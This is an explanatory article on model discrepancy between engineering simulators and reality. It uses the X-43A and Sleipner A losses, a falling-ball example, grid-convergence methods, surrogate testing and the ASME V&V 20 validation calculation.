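# Model discrepancy: how engineering simulators differ from reality and when to trust tests run in them

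## What model discrepancy is and why it matters

Engineers use computer programs to predict how an aircraft, a building or a robot will behave, often in conditions that are too expensive or dangerous to test. These programs simplify the real system, so their results differ from its behaviour in the same way on every run. Statisticians call this difference model discrepancy, and roboticists call it the sim-to-real gap or the reality gap. The discrepancy becomes dangerous when people act on simulated results without knowing how large it is, as NASA did in June 2001 with the first flight of the X-43A.

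The X-43A was a 12-foot unpiloted aircraft that NASA built to test a scramjet, an engine that burns its fuel in a supersonic airflow. A booster rocket had to bring it to Mach 7, seven times the speed of sound, before the engine could start. On 2 June a B-52 released the booster over the Pacific with the X-43A on its nose. About 11.5 seconds after release, as the booster pitched up, it began to roll from side to side two and a half times a second, each swing wider than the last. The rudder's motor stalled at 13 seconds, and the fins began to break off half a second later. The range safety officer destroyed the vehicle at 48.6 seconds.

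The booster was the first stage of Pegasus, a rocket that normally launches satellites. On its usual path it would have been too fast for a Mach 7 test, so the project released it at 24,000 feet and Mach 0.5 instead of 40,000 feet and Mach 0.8, according to *A Chief Engineer's View of the NASA X-43A Scramjet Flight Test* (Marshall, Corpening and Sherrill). Because air is denser at the lower altitude, the booster met a dynamic pressure (the pressure due to the oncoming air) of 650 pounds per square foot near the speed of sound, compared with about 300 on a typical Pegasus flight. Peebles, the project's historian, writes in *Learning from Experience* that this change received little testing. Engineers relied on existing Pegasus data and a modified Pegasus wind-tunnel model, and filled the gaps by linear interpolation. They put far more work into the separation of the aircraft from the booster,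 which was new and looked frightening.

The X-43A Mishap Investigation Board's *Report of Findings X-43A Mishap* (2003) attributed the loss to inaccurate models, which had led the designers to overestimate the control system's margins. The model of the fin actuators, the motors and gears that turn the fins, misrepresented some components and made the assembly stiffer than it was. For the aerodynamic model, engineers had entered wind-tunnel data incorrectly, misread other results because they had too few of them, and left out changes that the heat protection made to the vehicle's outer shape. The mass figures contained smaller errors. Analysts had also varied the uncertain parameters too little when they checked the design.

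These errors led analysts to overestimate the vehicle's gain margin in roll. A control system senses a roll and moves the fins to counter it. If it reacts too strongly, each correction overshoots and the oscillation grows. The gain margin is the factor by which the reaction could strengthen before that happens. Before the flight, analysts calculated a roll margin of 8 decibels, a factor of about 2.5, against a requirement of 6 decibels, a factor of 2. With the corrected models, the margin was less than 2 decibels, a factor of at most 1.26, but the vehicle was still predicted to be stable. The board could reproduce the loss only when it combined all the model errors with uncertainty in the parameters, and it concluded that no single error had caused the crash.

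A Pegasus flight in March 1999 had given some warning when the rocket swung widely in roll and yaw near the speed of sound and then recovered. Engineers improved the autopilot and the models, and later Pegasus flights succeeded, but those flights tested the models only at the normal dynamic pressure, not at twice that. The second X-43A flew successfully in March 2004. By then the team had better models, but *Review of X-43A Return to Flight Activities and Current Status* (Reubush, Nguyen and Rausch) reports that it had also removed propellant from the booster so that the launch could return to 40,000 feet. The success is therefore weak evidence for the new models on their own.

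### Terms and the basic equation

A simulator is a computer program that calculates how a system behaves. Its output is written η(x, θ), where x is the conditions, such as altitude, speed or time, and θ is the parameters, quantities inside the program whose values someone has to supply. When a single run takes hours or days, analysts often use a surrogate model, or emulator, in place of the simulator. This is a fast statistical or neural approximation fitted to a limited number of simulator runs.

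Calibration sets parameters whose values are not known from theory or earlier measurement, so that the simulator agrees with observations. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly. Validation measures how well the simulator represents the real system. The National Academies' *Overview and Study Charter*, the opening chapter of a 2012 report on complex models, ties validation to the simulator's intended use. A simulator may predict the average stress in a part well but the maximum stress badly. Likewise, Pegasus models that were adequate for satellite launches were inadequate for the X-43A.

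The equation that connects a simulator with reality follows Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*:

y(x) = η(x, θ*) + δ(x) + ε

In words, an observation y equals the simulator's output at the best parameter values θ*, plus the discrepancy δ, plus the measurement error ε.

A ball that falls from a tower illustrates every term. Suppose the simulator is the school formula without air resistance, in which the ball falls ½gt² metres in t seconds. The condition x is the time, and the parameter θ is g, the acceleration due to gravity. Real air slows the ball, and the formula contains no air, so the effect of drag is the discrepancy. The measurement error is the small slip in reading the height or pressing the stopwatch, sometimes one way and sometimes the other. (A stopwatch that always runs fast is a different matter, because it shifts every reading in the same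 direction.)

The BAND Framework's *Ball Drop Example*, a tutorial for calibration software, illustrates this with synthetic data. A formula that includes drag, with g = 9.81 m/s² and a terminal speed of 20 m/s, represents reality. Calibrating the drag-free simulator against these data gives g = 7.48 m/s², with a standard deviation of 0.09. The table compares the distances fallen.

| Time | Fall with drag ("reality") | Simulator, g = 9.81 | Simulator, g = 7.48 |
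|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 1.21 m | 1.23 m | 0.94 m |
| 3.4 s | 41.2 m | 56.7 m | 43.2 m |
| 3.8 s | 48.7 m | 70.8 m | 54.0 m |

With the true g, the discrepancy is about a centimetre after half a second and 22 metres after 3.8 seconds. With the fitted g, the late errors are much smaller, but the simulated ball falls too slowly at the start and too fast at the end. No value of g can reproduce the effect of drag, because drag changes the shape of the curve. The calibration still gives a narrow error bar for g, and the true value lies about 26 standard deviations outside it.

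"Best" can mean two things in this example. The best value of g could be the physical constant, 9.81, in which case δ is the whole effect of drag, or it could be the value that fits the data most closely, in which case δ is the smaller error that changes sign. Anyone who quotes a discrepancy therefore has to state which parameter values it was calculated with.

### Where the errors come from

The National Research Council's *Sources of Uncertainty and Error* (2012) follows an analyst who simulates an aluminium rod striking an aluminium plate at high speed. Together with the ball and the booster, it supplies an instance of each main source of error:

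- Missing or simplified physics. The analyst treats the metal as a compressible fluid and ignores its strength, an assumption that holds only if the impact is fast enough.
- Wrong parameter values. The X-43A analysts assumed too little flexibility in the fin actuators.
- Wrong inputs and boundary conditions. The real rod may arrive at a slightly different speed from the simulated one, or the simulated shape may lack details of the real part, as the booster's did.
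- Numerical approximation. A computer replaces continuous equations with calculations on a finite grid, and a coarse grid blurs sharp features such as shock waves. Programming mistakes add errors of their own.
- Surrogate approximation. The BAND Framework tutorial fits a surrogate to 50 values of g, and its heights differ from those of the drag-free formula by 0.19 metres on average (root mean square).

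Papers differ in what they count as discrepancy. In the equation above, parameter error is separate from δ, which is the error that remains when the parameters are at their best values. *Learning model discrepancy* (Gardner, Rogers and Lord, 2021) counts both missing physics and numerical approximation as discrepancy. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (Smyl, 2025) splits the total error into structural, parametric and numerical parts, but warns that these often cannot be separated using data. For example, if the ball lands later than the simulator predicts, the simulator's g may be too high or its drag force may be missing, and a single landing time is not enough to determine which.

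### Why more runs do not remove it

Measurement errors scatter around zero. If an experimenter drops the ball a hundred times from the same height and averages the readings, the random error shrinks to a tenth of that in a single reading. The average approaches the simulator's output plus the discrepancy, δ. Because δ is the same on every drop, repetition measures it more precisely but doesn't reduce it.

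Repeating the simulation helps even less, because a deterministic program returns the same number each time. Analysts often run thousands of simulations with randomly varied parameters, which is called Monte Carlo simulation. This shows how much uncertainty in the parameters spreads the output, but every run still leaves out the same drag force or contains the same wrongly entered wind-tunnel data. More runs of the faulty X-43A models would have made the estimated margin more precise, but it would still have been wrong.

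If an analysis has no term for discrepancy, more data can make wrong estimates look more certain. Nuclear TALENT's *The ball-drop model*, part of a course in nuclear theory, again fits a drag-free simulator to synthetic data with drag, first using heights alone, then adding velocities, then accelerations. Without δ, the estimated parameters are wrong, and their error bars shrink with each new kind of measurement. The error bars also shrink when δ is included, but they continue to cover the true values.

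### Lack of knowledge and natural variability

Discrepancy comes from ignorance, which needs different handling from chance. The National Academies explain the difference with a stockpile of 100 weapons. If one weapon in ten leaves the factory faulty, at random, the stockpile will contain about ten duds, and the chance that all 100 fail is negligible. Now suppose that the factory is perfect but the design rests on untested science, which experts give a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. Each weapon still has a 10 per cent chance of failing, but there is now a 10 per cent chance that all 100 fail together.

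Statisticians call natural variability aleatory uncertainty and lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. One successful firing would remove the epistemic uncertainty about the science but barely change the estimate of factory faults, which are aleatory. In a flight simulation, gusts of wind vary from one flight to the next, while an error in the actuator model affects every vehicle of that design. A single failure probability that combines the two kinds of uncertainty doesn't show whether failures will come one at a time or all at once. Many scientists object to using the same probability calculus for both, but the National Academies do so. Their stockpile example shows that the joint probability of several failures still distinguishes the two cases.

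### Describing an unknown error with a Gaussian process

Since δ has a value for every condition x and nobody knows its formula, an analyst needs a way to state what kinds of curve are plausible. A Gaussian process does this. It is a probability distribution over whole functions, under which the value at any single x follows the familiar bell curve and the values at neighbouring points tend to be similar. Nuclear TALENT's *The KOH and BOH frameworks* builds it from a covariance function, whose standard form is

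k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

The variance σ² sets how far the discrepancy is likely to stray from zero. The correlation length ℓ sets the distance over which knowing the error at one point helps predict the error at another. The correlation is 0.61 between points one correlation length apart and 0.01 between points three lengths apart. Curves with a short ℓ therefore wiggle more rapidly than curves with a long one.

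If the correlation length for the falling ball is one second, we can infer a lot from an observed error at 3.4 seconds about the error at 3.8 seconds (correlation 0.92), but almost nothing about the error at half a second. Observations make curves that pass far from them less probable. The curves that remain probable lie close together near the data and spread out again a few correlation lengths away.

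The standard covariance function assumes the same variance everywhere, but the error here grows from a centimetre to 22 metres. Nuclear TALENT finds that this function predicts well at times where there are data but is not informative enough to estimate g reliably. Analysts can use physical judgement to choose a better one. Drag matters little while the ball is slow, so the variance should grow with time. Kennedy and O'Hagan combine a Gaussian process for the discrepancy with the unknown parameters in a full statistical calibration. Analysts also use Gaussian processes as surrogates, to predict the simulator's output at settings they have not run.

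### Different names, and what a user needs to ask

Statisticians also call model discrepancy model inadequacy or bias, and engineers call it model-form error or structural uncertainty. Roboticists' terms, such as "reality gap", are broader. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) lists differences in dynamics, perception, actuation and system design, and includes wrong physical parameters and the choice of numerical integration among the causes of the dynamics gap. *Physical AI* (2026) likewise attributes that gap to wrong parameters or a missing mechanism, which is close to the statisticians' account. It also describes gaps that the equation above does not cover. For example, a robot may meet objects that were not in its simulated training, or the simulator may count an insertion as a success because the part reached the right depth, although the part would not hold in a real fixture. Such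 gaps can affect whether a test is passed as well as how accurate its numbers are.

Whatever the name, the word "validated" settles little. The National Academies' *Model Validation and Prediction* holds that a validation statement must specify the quantity, the accuracy and the range of conditions for which it applies. Someone who has to rely on a simulated result therefore needs answers to several questions:

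- Which quantity does the decision turn on, and how accurate must it be? For the X-43A's control system, one such quantity was the roll gain margin, with a floor of 6 decibels.
- How large are the coding, numerical and surrogate errors in that particular quantity?
- Which measurements of the real system has anyone compared with the simulator, and did the same measurements also serve to set its parameters?
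- How much disagreement remained, and does the stated uncertainty include it or only the spread from uncertain parameters?
- How far do the conditions of use lie from the conditions of the tests? With many parameters almost every new case is an extrapolation in some direction, and the booster's dynamic pressure, at twice the usual value, was one that the project could have read off before the flight.

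## Checking for numerical and surrogate errors first

So far η has stood for the simulator's output as if the program solved its equations exactly. In practice the output, written η_h, also depends on the spacing h of the computer's grid. When an analyst subtracts the output from a measurement, the difference is

y − η_h = (η − η_h) + δ + ε

The numerical error, η − η_h, comes from the program and the grid rather than from missing physics. Without a bound on it, an analyst can't tell how much of a mismatch to attribute to the model.

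Numerical error and model discrepancy can also cancel. Suppose a simulator and an experiment both give 0.900 for some quantity. On a grid twice as fine, the simulator gives 0.960, and on one twice as fine again, 0.975. The results are converging to about 0.98, so the equations disagree with the experiment by about 0.08, which the error on the coarse grid had hidden. If the analyst had tuned a parameter to reach the original agreement, the fit would fail as soon as somebody refined the grid.

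Engineers use code verification to look for mistakes in the program and solution verification to estimate the numerical error in a particular run. Roy (2004), in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, advises verifying the code once for each set of program options and verifying the solution for every simulation that differs significantly from earlier ones.

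### Finding mistakes in the code

The simplest check is to run the program on a problem with a known answer. For example, a program might calculate how far a dropped ball falls without drag, using time steps of h seconds and the speed at the start of each step. After two seconds the exact fall is 19.62 metres. The program gives 18.64 metres with steps of 0.1 seconds and 19.13 metres with steps of 0.05 seconds. Halving the step halves the error, so the method is first-order accurate. The error of a method of order p is proportional to h^p, so halving the step divides it by 2^p.

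Theory supplies the formal order that a method should have. Two runs supply the observed order:

p = ln(E_coarse / E_fine) / ln r

Here E is the error against the exact answer and r is the ratio of the two spacings. Roy recommends accepting a code only if the observed order matches the formal order. This test is stricter than checking that the error is small or shrinking, because many coding mistakes leave an error that shrinks too slowly.

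Few complicated equations have exact solutions, and those that exist often leave part of the program untested. Roy gives the example of flow between two parallel plates, one of which moves. The fluid's velocity varies linearly across the gap, so the viscosity term, a second derivative, is zero everywhere. A mistake in that term's coefficient would not change the result.

The method of manufactured solutions avoids this by choosing the answer first. For a ball with drag, the program solves dv/dt = g − kv², where v is the speed and k the strength of the drag. The analyst picks v = sin t, which no falling ball follows, and substitutes it into the equation. The left side becomes cos t and the right side g − k sin² t, so the two differ by

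s(t) = cos t − g + k sin² t

The analyst adds the source term s(t) to the right side of the equation in the program, which makes sin t the exact solution of the modified equation. As the time step shrinks, the runs should converge to sin t at the method's formal order of accuracy. If the programmer typed +kv² instead of −kv², the runs will converge to a different curve.

Comparing successive grids would miss that mistake, because the faulty program also converges smoothly, but to the wrong curve. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) makes this point about a set of equation solvers intended for training language models, and reports both kinds of test for them.

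The method also works on large codes. Roy describes a test of two gas-flow programs on five grids, from 9 × 9 to 129 × 129 points, using a manufactured solution built from sines and cosines. Both programs reached second-order accuracy, as theory predicted.

Salari and Knupp write in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* that the method can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy, but generally not one that only makes the program slow or prone to crash. The tester must be able to change the source code. Roy considered its use on problems with shock waves an open research question. The method also doesn't check inputs, so it would not have caught the wrongly entered wind-tunnel data for the X-43A.

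### Estimating the error on a grid

In a real application nobody knows the exact answer, so the analyst estimates the error from how the results change between grids. The three results from the example above are enough for this calculation.

| Grid | Relative spacing | Result | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse (f₃) | 4 | 0.900 | 0.080 |
| Medium (f₂) | 2 | 0.960 | 0.020 |
| Fine (f₁) | 1 | 0.975 | 0.005 |

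The method assumes that each result equals the exact solution plus an error proportional to h^p. The unknown exact solution drops out when one result is subtracted from another, and the ratio of the two differences gives the observed order:

p = ln[(f₃ − f₂) / (f₂ − f₁)] / ln r = ln(0.060 / 0.015) / ln 2 = 2

Richardson extrapolation then estimates the result on an infinitely fine grid:

f ≈ f₁ + (f₁ − f₂) / (r^p − 1) = 0.975 + 0.015 / 3 = 0.980

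Richardson applied the technique to stresses in a masonry dam, which he had calculated by hand. The true solution is as likely to lie above the extrapolated value as below it, so engineers usually report an error band around the fine-grid result. The standard band is the grid convergence index, which Roache proposed in 1994 in *Perspective*:

GCI = F × |(f₂ − f₁) / f₁| / (r^p − 1) = 1.25 × 0.0154 / 3 = 0.64%

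This puts the solution between about 0.969 and 0.981. The safety factor F is 1.25 when three grids give an observed order that matches the formal one. With only two grids, the analyst must assume the order. Roache recommends a factor of 3 in that case, which would widen the band here to 1.5 per cent. Roy cites two fluid-flow studies in which 1.25 worked well, in one case on the finer grids, but says experts disagree about which factor would give 95 per cent confidence.

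Some researchers report only the percentage difference between solutions on two grids. A difference of 5 per cent can mean an error of 0.7 per cent for a third-order method when the grid spacing is halved, or 9.1 per cent for a first-order method when the spacing is reduced by a factor of 1.5. An analyst could also make the difference arbitrarily small by barely refining the grid.

The procedure fails when no single power of h dominates the error, which happens on grids that are too coarse. If the three results were 0.900, 0.960 and 0.950, the differences would have opposite signs, so the formula for p would require the logarithm of a negative number. With 0.960, 0.970 and 0.985, the observed order would be −0.6 because the results change more with each refinement. Phillips and Roy (2014) restrict Richardson extrapolation to sufficiently fine grids for this reason, and Roy warns that no safety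 factor is sure to be large enough on coarser ones. The solver must also have finished iterating, because extrapolation amplifies any remaining iteration error. Roy wants that error to be at least a hundred times smaller than the grid error.

Jumps in the solution can keep the error from falling as predicted, even on fine grids. Roy shows the heating of a sharp cone at Mach 8, computed on three grids. In the smooth part of the flow, the estimated error fell from as much as 8 per cent to about 0.5 per cent as the grid was refined, which matches second-order accuracy. The error did not follow this pattern where the flow became turbulent and the heating rose sharply.

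One common check on whether grids are fine enough can show only that the two finest grids give similar results. NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a NASA tutorial, applies it to a calculation of how much of the oncoming air's pressure an engine inlet preserves. From coarsest to finest, three grids give 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050, with an observed order of convergence, p, of 1.79 against a theoretical 2. The tutorial takes the grid convergence index, an estimate of the error due to grid spacing, for the two coarser grids and divides it by r^p times the index for the two finer ones, where r is the grid refinement ratio. The result is 1.002, and the tutorial concludes from this value near 1 that the grids are well within the required range. But when p comes from the same three results, this ratio always equals the finest grid's result divided by the second finest's, so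 it is close to 1 whenever those two results are close, whatever the order. Comparing the observed order with the theoretical one, or running a fourth grid, does test whether the grids are fine enough.

### The loss of Sleipner A

On 23 August 1991, contractors in a Norwegian fjord were lowering the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform so that they could float the deck onto it. A wall cracked, water poured in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank within 18 minutes. Nobody was hurt, but the total loss was about $700 million. The wall was part of a tricell, one of the small triangular spaces between the base's large round cells. The tricells were open to the sea, so their walls had to resist the full water pressure.

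The designers had used the finite element method, which divides a structure into small blocks and calculates the forces in each. Their model of the platform had 23,000 of these blocks. Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) reports that the owner, Statoil, found errors in the calculated shear forces, which push neighbouring slices of the wall past each other. In the area that failed, the calculated forces were 53 per cent of the correct values. That is an underestimate of 47 per cent, although later accounts put it at 43 or 45 per cent.

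Wackers (2004), in *Resonating Cultures*, traced the cause through internal reports and interviews with the engineers. To shorten the tricell walls without thickening them, the team had filled the sharp corners with an extra triangular element. This reduced the number of elements in each wall from six to four, and some were skewed by 13 or 26 degrees. An outside verification firm raised concerns about irregular elements. Consultants reviewed them and proposed corrections elsewhere, but the team left the tricell elements unchanged because it judged them harmless. A senior engineer later said the accident had taught them that six elements was the right number.

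Wackers argues that "error" is the wrong word, since the team's handbook allowed skew angles of up to 45 degrees and the team had used similar elements on an earlier platform. He is right that no rule forbade these elements, but meeting a limit on angles doesn't show how large the error in the shear force is. The team could have estimated that error by repeating the analysis with finer meshes.

A hand calculation would have been even quicker. NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), an exercise from an engineering simulation association, shows that each end of the wall must carry half the load by symmetry. On a strip five metres long under a pressure of one newton per square metre, that is 2.5 newtons. The forces at the corners of the elements gave exactly this value even on the coarsest mesh. Adding up the stresses inside the elements, a standard method, gave a shear force with the wrong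 sign on one side of the critical section when the mesh was coarse. Even on the finest mesh, the answer varied by 0.47 newtons depending on where the analyst read the stresses. An analyst therefore has to refine the method of extracting the result as well as the mesh.

The numerical error was only one cause of the platform's sinking. The platform's design firm hired Collins and Vecchio to study the failure. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) reports that the design formulas also overestimated the wall's strength. They predicted failure under 120 metres of water, but the wall broke at about 65. A better analysis after the accident gave 62. Statoil also found fault with the steel reinforcement and concluded that correct forces alone would not have produced a sound joint. Both calculation errors made the walls seem safer than they were, so the software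 never listed them among the places for engineers to check by hand. Engineers designed the replacement with slide-rule methods while others corrected the programs.

### Fitting and testing a surrogate

A surrogate adds another layer of approximation, and the analyst has to choose which simulator runs to build it from. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (Collins, Huerta and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The analyst spreads the input settings across the whole range of interest, runs the simulator at each, fits the surrogate and tests it. If the surrogate is not accurate enough, the analyst adds runs or changes the type of surrogate.

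In a Gaussian process emulator, the random function represents the simulator's own output instead of the discrepancy. Suppose the simulator has run once and returned y₁, where the analyst had expected m. At another setting, whose correlation with the first is ρ, the emulator's prediction and variance are

mean = m + ρ(y₁ − m), variance = σ²(1 − ρ²)

At the setting of the run itself, ρ is 1, so the emulator reproduces y₁ and the uncertainty is zero. One correlation length away, ρ is 0.61 and the prediction moves 61 per cent of the way from m to y₁, with a standard deviation of 0.79σ. With many runs the same rule takes a matrix form:

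mean = m + kᵀK⁻¹(y − m), variance = σ² − kᵀK⁻¹k

K holds the covariances between the runs, and k holds those between the runs and the new setting. The computing time for the exact calculation grows with the cube of the number of runs, so ten times as many runs take about a thousand times as long.

A neural surrogate is a network of simple functions with many adjustable weights. The developer chooses its size, and an optimisation program changes the weights step by step to reduce the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the simulator's. Networks can handle far more inputs and data than an exact Gaussian process, but they need many simulator runs. Training from different random starting weights gives different networks.

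To test either kind, the analyst compares its predictions with simulator runs that were not used to fit it. In cross-validation, the analyst sets aside each portion of the runs in turn and refits on the rest. If an emulator gives error bars, the analyst also needs to check whether about 95 per cent of the held-out results fall inside its 95 per cent intervals.

An average error over held-out runs can hide a serious failure. A surrogate might have an error of 0.2 per cent on 990 held-out runs and 20 per cent on the other ten. Its average error is only 0.4 per cent, but the ten bad runs may all lie near the speed at which a wing stalls. A small test may miss such a region altogether. If the region covers 1 per cent of the settings, 100 randomly chosen runs have a 37 per cent chance of including none from it. Optimisation makes this more dangerous, because a search for the best design tends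 to end where the surrogate's error makes the design look better than it is. Analysts should therefore report the worst errors and where they occur, and run the real simulator at any setting on which a decision depends.

Held-out runs have another limitation, according to Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025) in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*. A single test score doesn't measure how the error changes with more data or a larger network. Many networks have no theoretical convergence rate to compare with, and the error often stops falling because the optimiser gets stuck. They recommend repeating the training with different samples and random starting points, and reporting how much the error varies. They also propose a counterpart to the manufactured solution, in which the analyst generates data from a network with known weights and checks whether training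 recovers its predictions.

The error bars of neural surrogates need particularly careful checking. The 2026 review by Collins and colleagues leaves out Bayesian neural networks because, in many practical settings, their error bars are not yet as reliable as those of Gaussian processes and related methods.

### Feeding a surrogate its own output

Many surrogates predict only a short step ahead. To cover a longer period, the user feeds each prediction back in as the next input. Learned weather models work this way, and may also meet weather unlike any in their training data. Each step adds a new error and carries the old ones forward. If the new error is at most e, and the simulated system multiplies an existing error by at most L per step, the total after n steps is at most

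e(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

With a new error of 0.1 per cent per step, the limits are as follows.

| Effect on existing errors | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink by 10% per step (L = 0.9) | 0.7% | 1% |
| Stay the same (L = 1) | 1% | 10% |
| Grow by 5% per step (L = 1.05) | 1.3% | 261% |

The three cases are hard to distinguish after ten steps but very different after a hundred. A ball near its terminal speed is an example of the first case, because drag damps any small error in its speed. These figures are for the worst case, where every new error is in the same direction. Random errors would partly cancel, but a surrogate's errors are often systematic.

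The calculation also holds only if the new error stays below 0.1 per cent at every state the surrogate produces. After a few dozen steps these states may differ from anything in the training runs, and the error per step then rises. Conventional solvers can have the same instability, but for linear equations, theory shows when it will occur. Developers of neural surrogates have to look for it by testing on complete held-out simulations at least as long as the intended use. They can reduce it by training over several steps at once.

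### What a perfect surrogate would still get wrong

The total error of a surrogate has two parts:

surrogate − reality = (surrogate − simulator) + (simulator − reality)

Held-out simulator runs measure only the difference between the surrogate and the simulator. For the falling ball, the drag-free simulator with the true g predicts a fall of 70.8 metres in 3.8 seconds, against 48.7 in reality. Suppose a surrogate predicts 70.6 metres. It differs from the simulator by 0.2 metres and from reality by 21.9. A perfect surrogate would match the simulator exactly, but its prediction would be slightly further from reality, at 22.1 metres.

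A surrogate also reproduces the numerical error of its training runs. If the developer trains it on runs that use the coarse grid from the earlier example, it will at best return 0.900 where the equations give 0.980. Jakeman and colleagues describe a neural surrogate for the flow of Greenland's Humboldt Glacier, trained on a simulator that uses a simplified form of the ice-flow equations to save computing time. The network can't restore what the simplification left out, however closely it matches its training data. Jakeman and colleagues suggest combining many quick runs with a few from a more accurate simulator.

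An analyst can allow for the surrogate's error without removing it. In one approach that Smyl reviews, the analyst runs the surrogate and the accurate model at the same settings, then shifts the surrogate's later predictions by the average difference and widens their error bars to account for the spread in the differences. This works less well if the difference varies strongly with the inputs. The correction also doesn't cover the gap between the accurate model and reality, which the analyst can find only by measuring the real system.

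### Claims about speed

Engineers use surrogates for their speed, but many published comparisons exaggerate it. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed papers that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Of the 76 that claimed to outperform a standard numerical method, 60 (79 per cent) used a weak baseline. McGreivy and Hakim also found evidence that researchers underreport negative results.

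Comparing the speed of two methods can be misleading when they differ in accuracy. In a two-dimensional flow simulation, doubling the grid spacing leaves a quarter of the cells and usually allows half as many time steps, so the run needs an eighth of the computation. Moving from the fine grid to the coarse one in the earlier example would make the solver 64 times faster and raise its error from 0.5 to 8 per cent. A surrogate with an 8 per cent error that runs 64 times faster than the fine-grid solver is therefore no faster than the ordinary solver on the coarse grid.

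Surrogates may still be useful despite these findings. The review covers only fluid-related equations, and 16 of the 76 papers did not rely on a weak baseline. Whether a surrogate saves computing time also depends on how often engineers use it. If training takes 500 simulator runs and an engineer needs 20 answers, running the simulator directly would take less time. If an uncertainty analysis needs 100,000 answers, even a surrogate only a few times faster than the best conventional solver of equal accuracy will save more time than its training took.

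## Measuring the mismatch against experiments

After bounding the numerical and surrogate errors, an analyst can compare the simulator with the real system. The value of that comparison depends mostly on the choice of experiment. A laboratory that tested only half-second drops of the ball would find nothing wrong with the drag-free formula, although the formula is off by 22 metres after 3.8 seconds.

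### Choosing the experiment

Choosing a validation experiment starts with the quantity on which the decision depends. Engineers often can't measure that quantity or reproduce the conditions of use in a laboratory. *Optimal Design of Validation Experiments for the Prediction of Quantities of Interest* (Paquette-Rufiange, Prudhomme and Laforest, 2023) proposes a way to choose a substitute experiment. The method uses the simulator to calculate how the quantity of interest responds to each parameter under the conditions of use, then searches for the feasible experiment whose measurements respond most similarly. Most earlier methods checked an experiment's relevance only after it had been run.

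Suppose the decision concerns the 3.8-second fall of a ball with a terminal speed of 20 m/s, but the laboratory is only three metres high. In 3.8 seconds, the ball falls 31 per cent less far than it would without drag. In a three-metre drop, drag reduces the distance it falls in the same time by only about 2.5 per cent. A lighter ball with a terminal speed of 5 m/s takes 0.95 seconds to fall three metres, and drag reduces its distance by the same 31 per cent as in the 3.8-second fall. If drag follows the same law for both balls, dropping the lighter one is a much better test.

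The example also shows a weakness of the method, which is that the sensitivities come from the simulator. An analyst who had only the drag-free formula would find no sensitivity to drag in either experiment, and so would have no reason to prefer the light ball. Somebody still has to think about what physics the simulator might lack.

One experiment tests one set of conditions, so a programme of tests should cover the range of intended use in the variables that matter, such as speed, load and temperature. This is hard for a digital twin, a simulator that engineers keep up to date with data from a particular machine, because they can compare it with reality only under conditions in which the machine has operated (*Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins*, 2025). Cost also limits testing. *Twins, pyramids and environments* (Wright, Khatry and colleagues,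 2026) describes the aerospace industry's testing pyramid, with a very large number of tests on materials at the bottom, fewer on components and assemblies, and very few on the complete product. The cheap tests isolate one piece of physics at a time, but only tests near the top can reveal errors in how the simulator models interactions between the pieces.

The experimenters must also measure the inputs. For example, a simulator of a loaded beam may need the stiffness of the beam's clamp. If nobody measured it, the analyst has to run the simulator over a range of plausible values. This produces a range of predictions, and even a wrong model may fit the experiment somewhere in that range. Ling and Mahadevan (2012), in *Quantitative model validation techniques*, call such an experiment partially characterised, and one with every input measured fully characterised.

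In *Validation*, Roy and Oberkampf (2012) recommend that modellers and experimenters design the test together and simulate it beforehand. They also recommend measuring at several levels of detail, from overall quantities to local ones. For a wing, these might be the total lift and the pressure at individual points. The local measurements are needed because pressure errors in different places can cancel in the total. The comparison should be blind, so the modellers receive the measured inputs and boundary conditions but not the results they must predict.

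A blind comparison also keeps the validation data out of calibration. Calibration can hide missing physics, as fitting g partly did for the ball.

Splitting the data in two doesn't guarantee an independent test, because modellers who can see both parts may calibrate the model to both. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) describes how hydrologists fit a groundwater model to one part of their data and test it on the rest. The model usually fails the test, so they adjust its parameters until it fits both parts. They then need new measurements to test it, because both parts are now calibration data.

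### The V&V 20 calculation

Many companies base their validation procedures on guidance from ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, according to Wright and colleagues. Its standard for fluid flow and heat transfer was published as V&V 20, and ASME (2026) now lists it as VVUQ 20. The approach grew out of a US Navy research programme that ran from 1996 to 2000. The programme examined whether designers of the next generation of ships could rely on flow simulations, and it included tests of model ships in three towing tanks. Coleman, who chaired the committee that wrote the standard, explains the method in *An Overview of ASME V&V 20*.

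The simulation result S and the measured value D each differ from the unknown true value T:

S = T + δ_model + δ_input + δ_num

D = T + δ_D

The four errors come from the model itself, from its inputs, from the numerical solution and from the measurement. Subtraction removes T and gives the comparison error:

E = S − D = δ_model + (δ_input + δ_num − δ_D)

Nobody knows the errors in the brackets, but an analyst can estimate the standard uncertainty (the likely size, expressed as a standard deviation) of each. If the errors are independent, the uncertainties combine as the root of the sum of their squares:

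u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

The model error then lies within E ± k·u_val, where k is about 2 for 95 per cent confidence if the combined error is roughly normal. V&V 20 defines model error as simulation minus reality, so it has the opposite sign to the δ in the basic equation.

Suppose a simulation gives 105 and the experiment 100, with standard uncertainties of 1 from the numerics, 2 from the inputs and 2 from the measurement. The difference E is then 5, and the combined uncertainty u_val is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. At two standard uncertainties, the model error lies between −1 and 11, so the comparison doesn't establish whether the simulator overpredicts or underpredicts. This is good enough for a decision that can tolerate an error of 12, but if the tolerance is 8, the model error could still exceed it.

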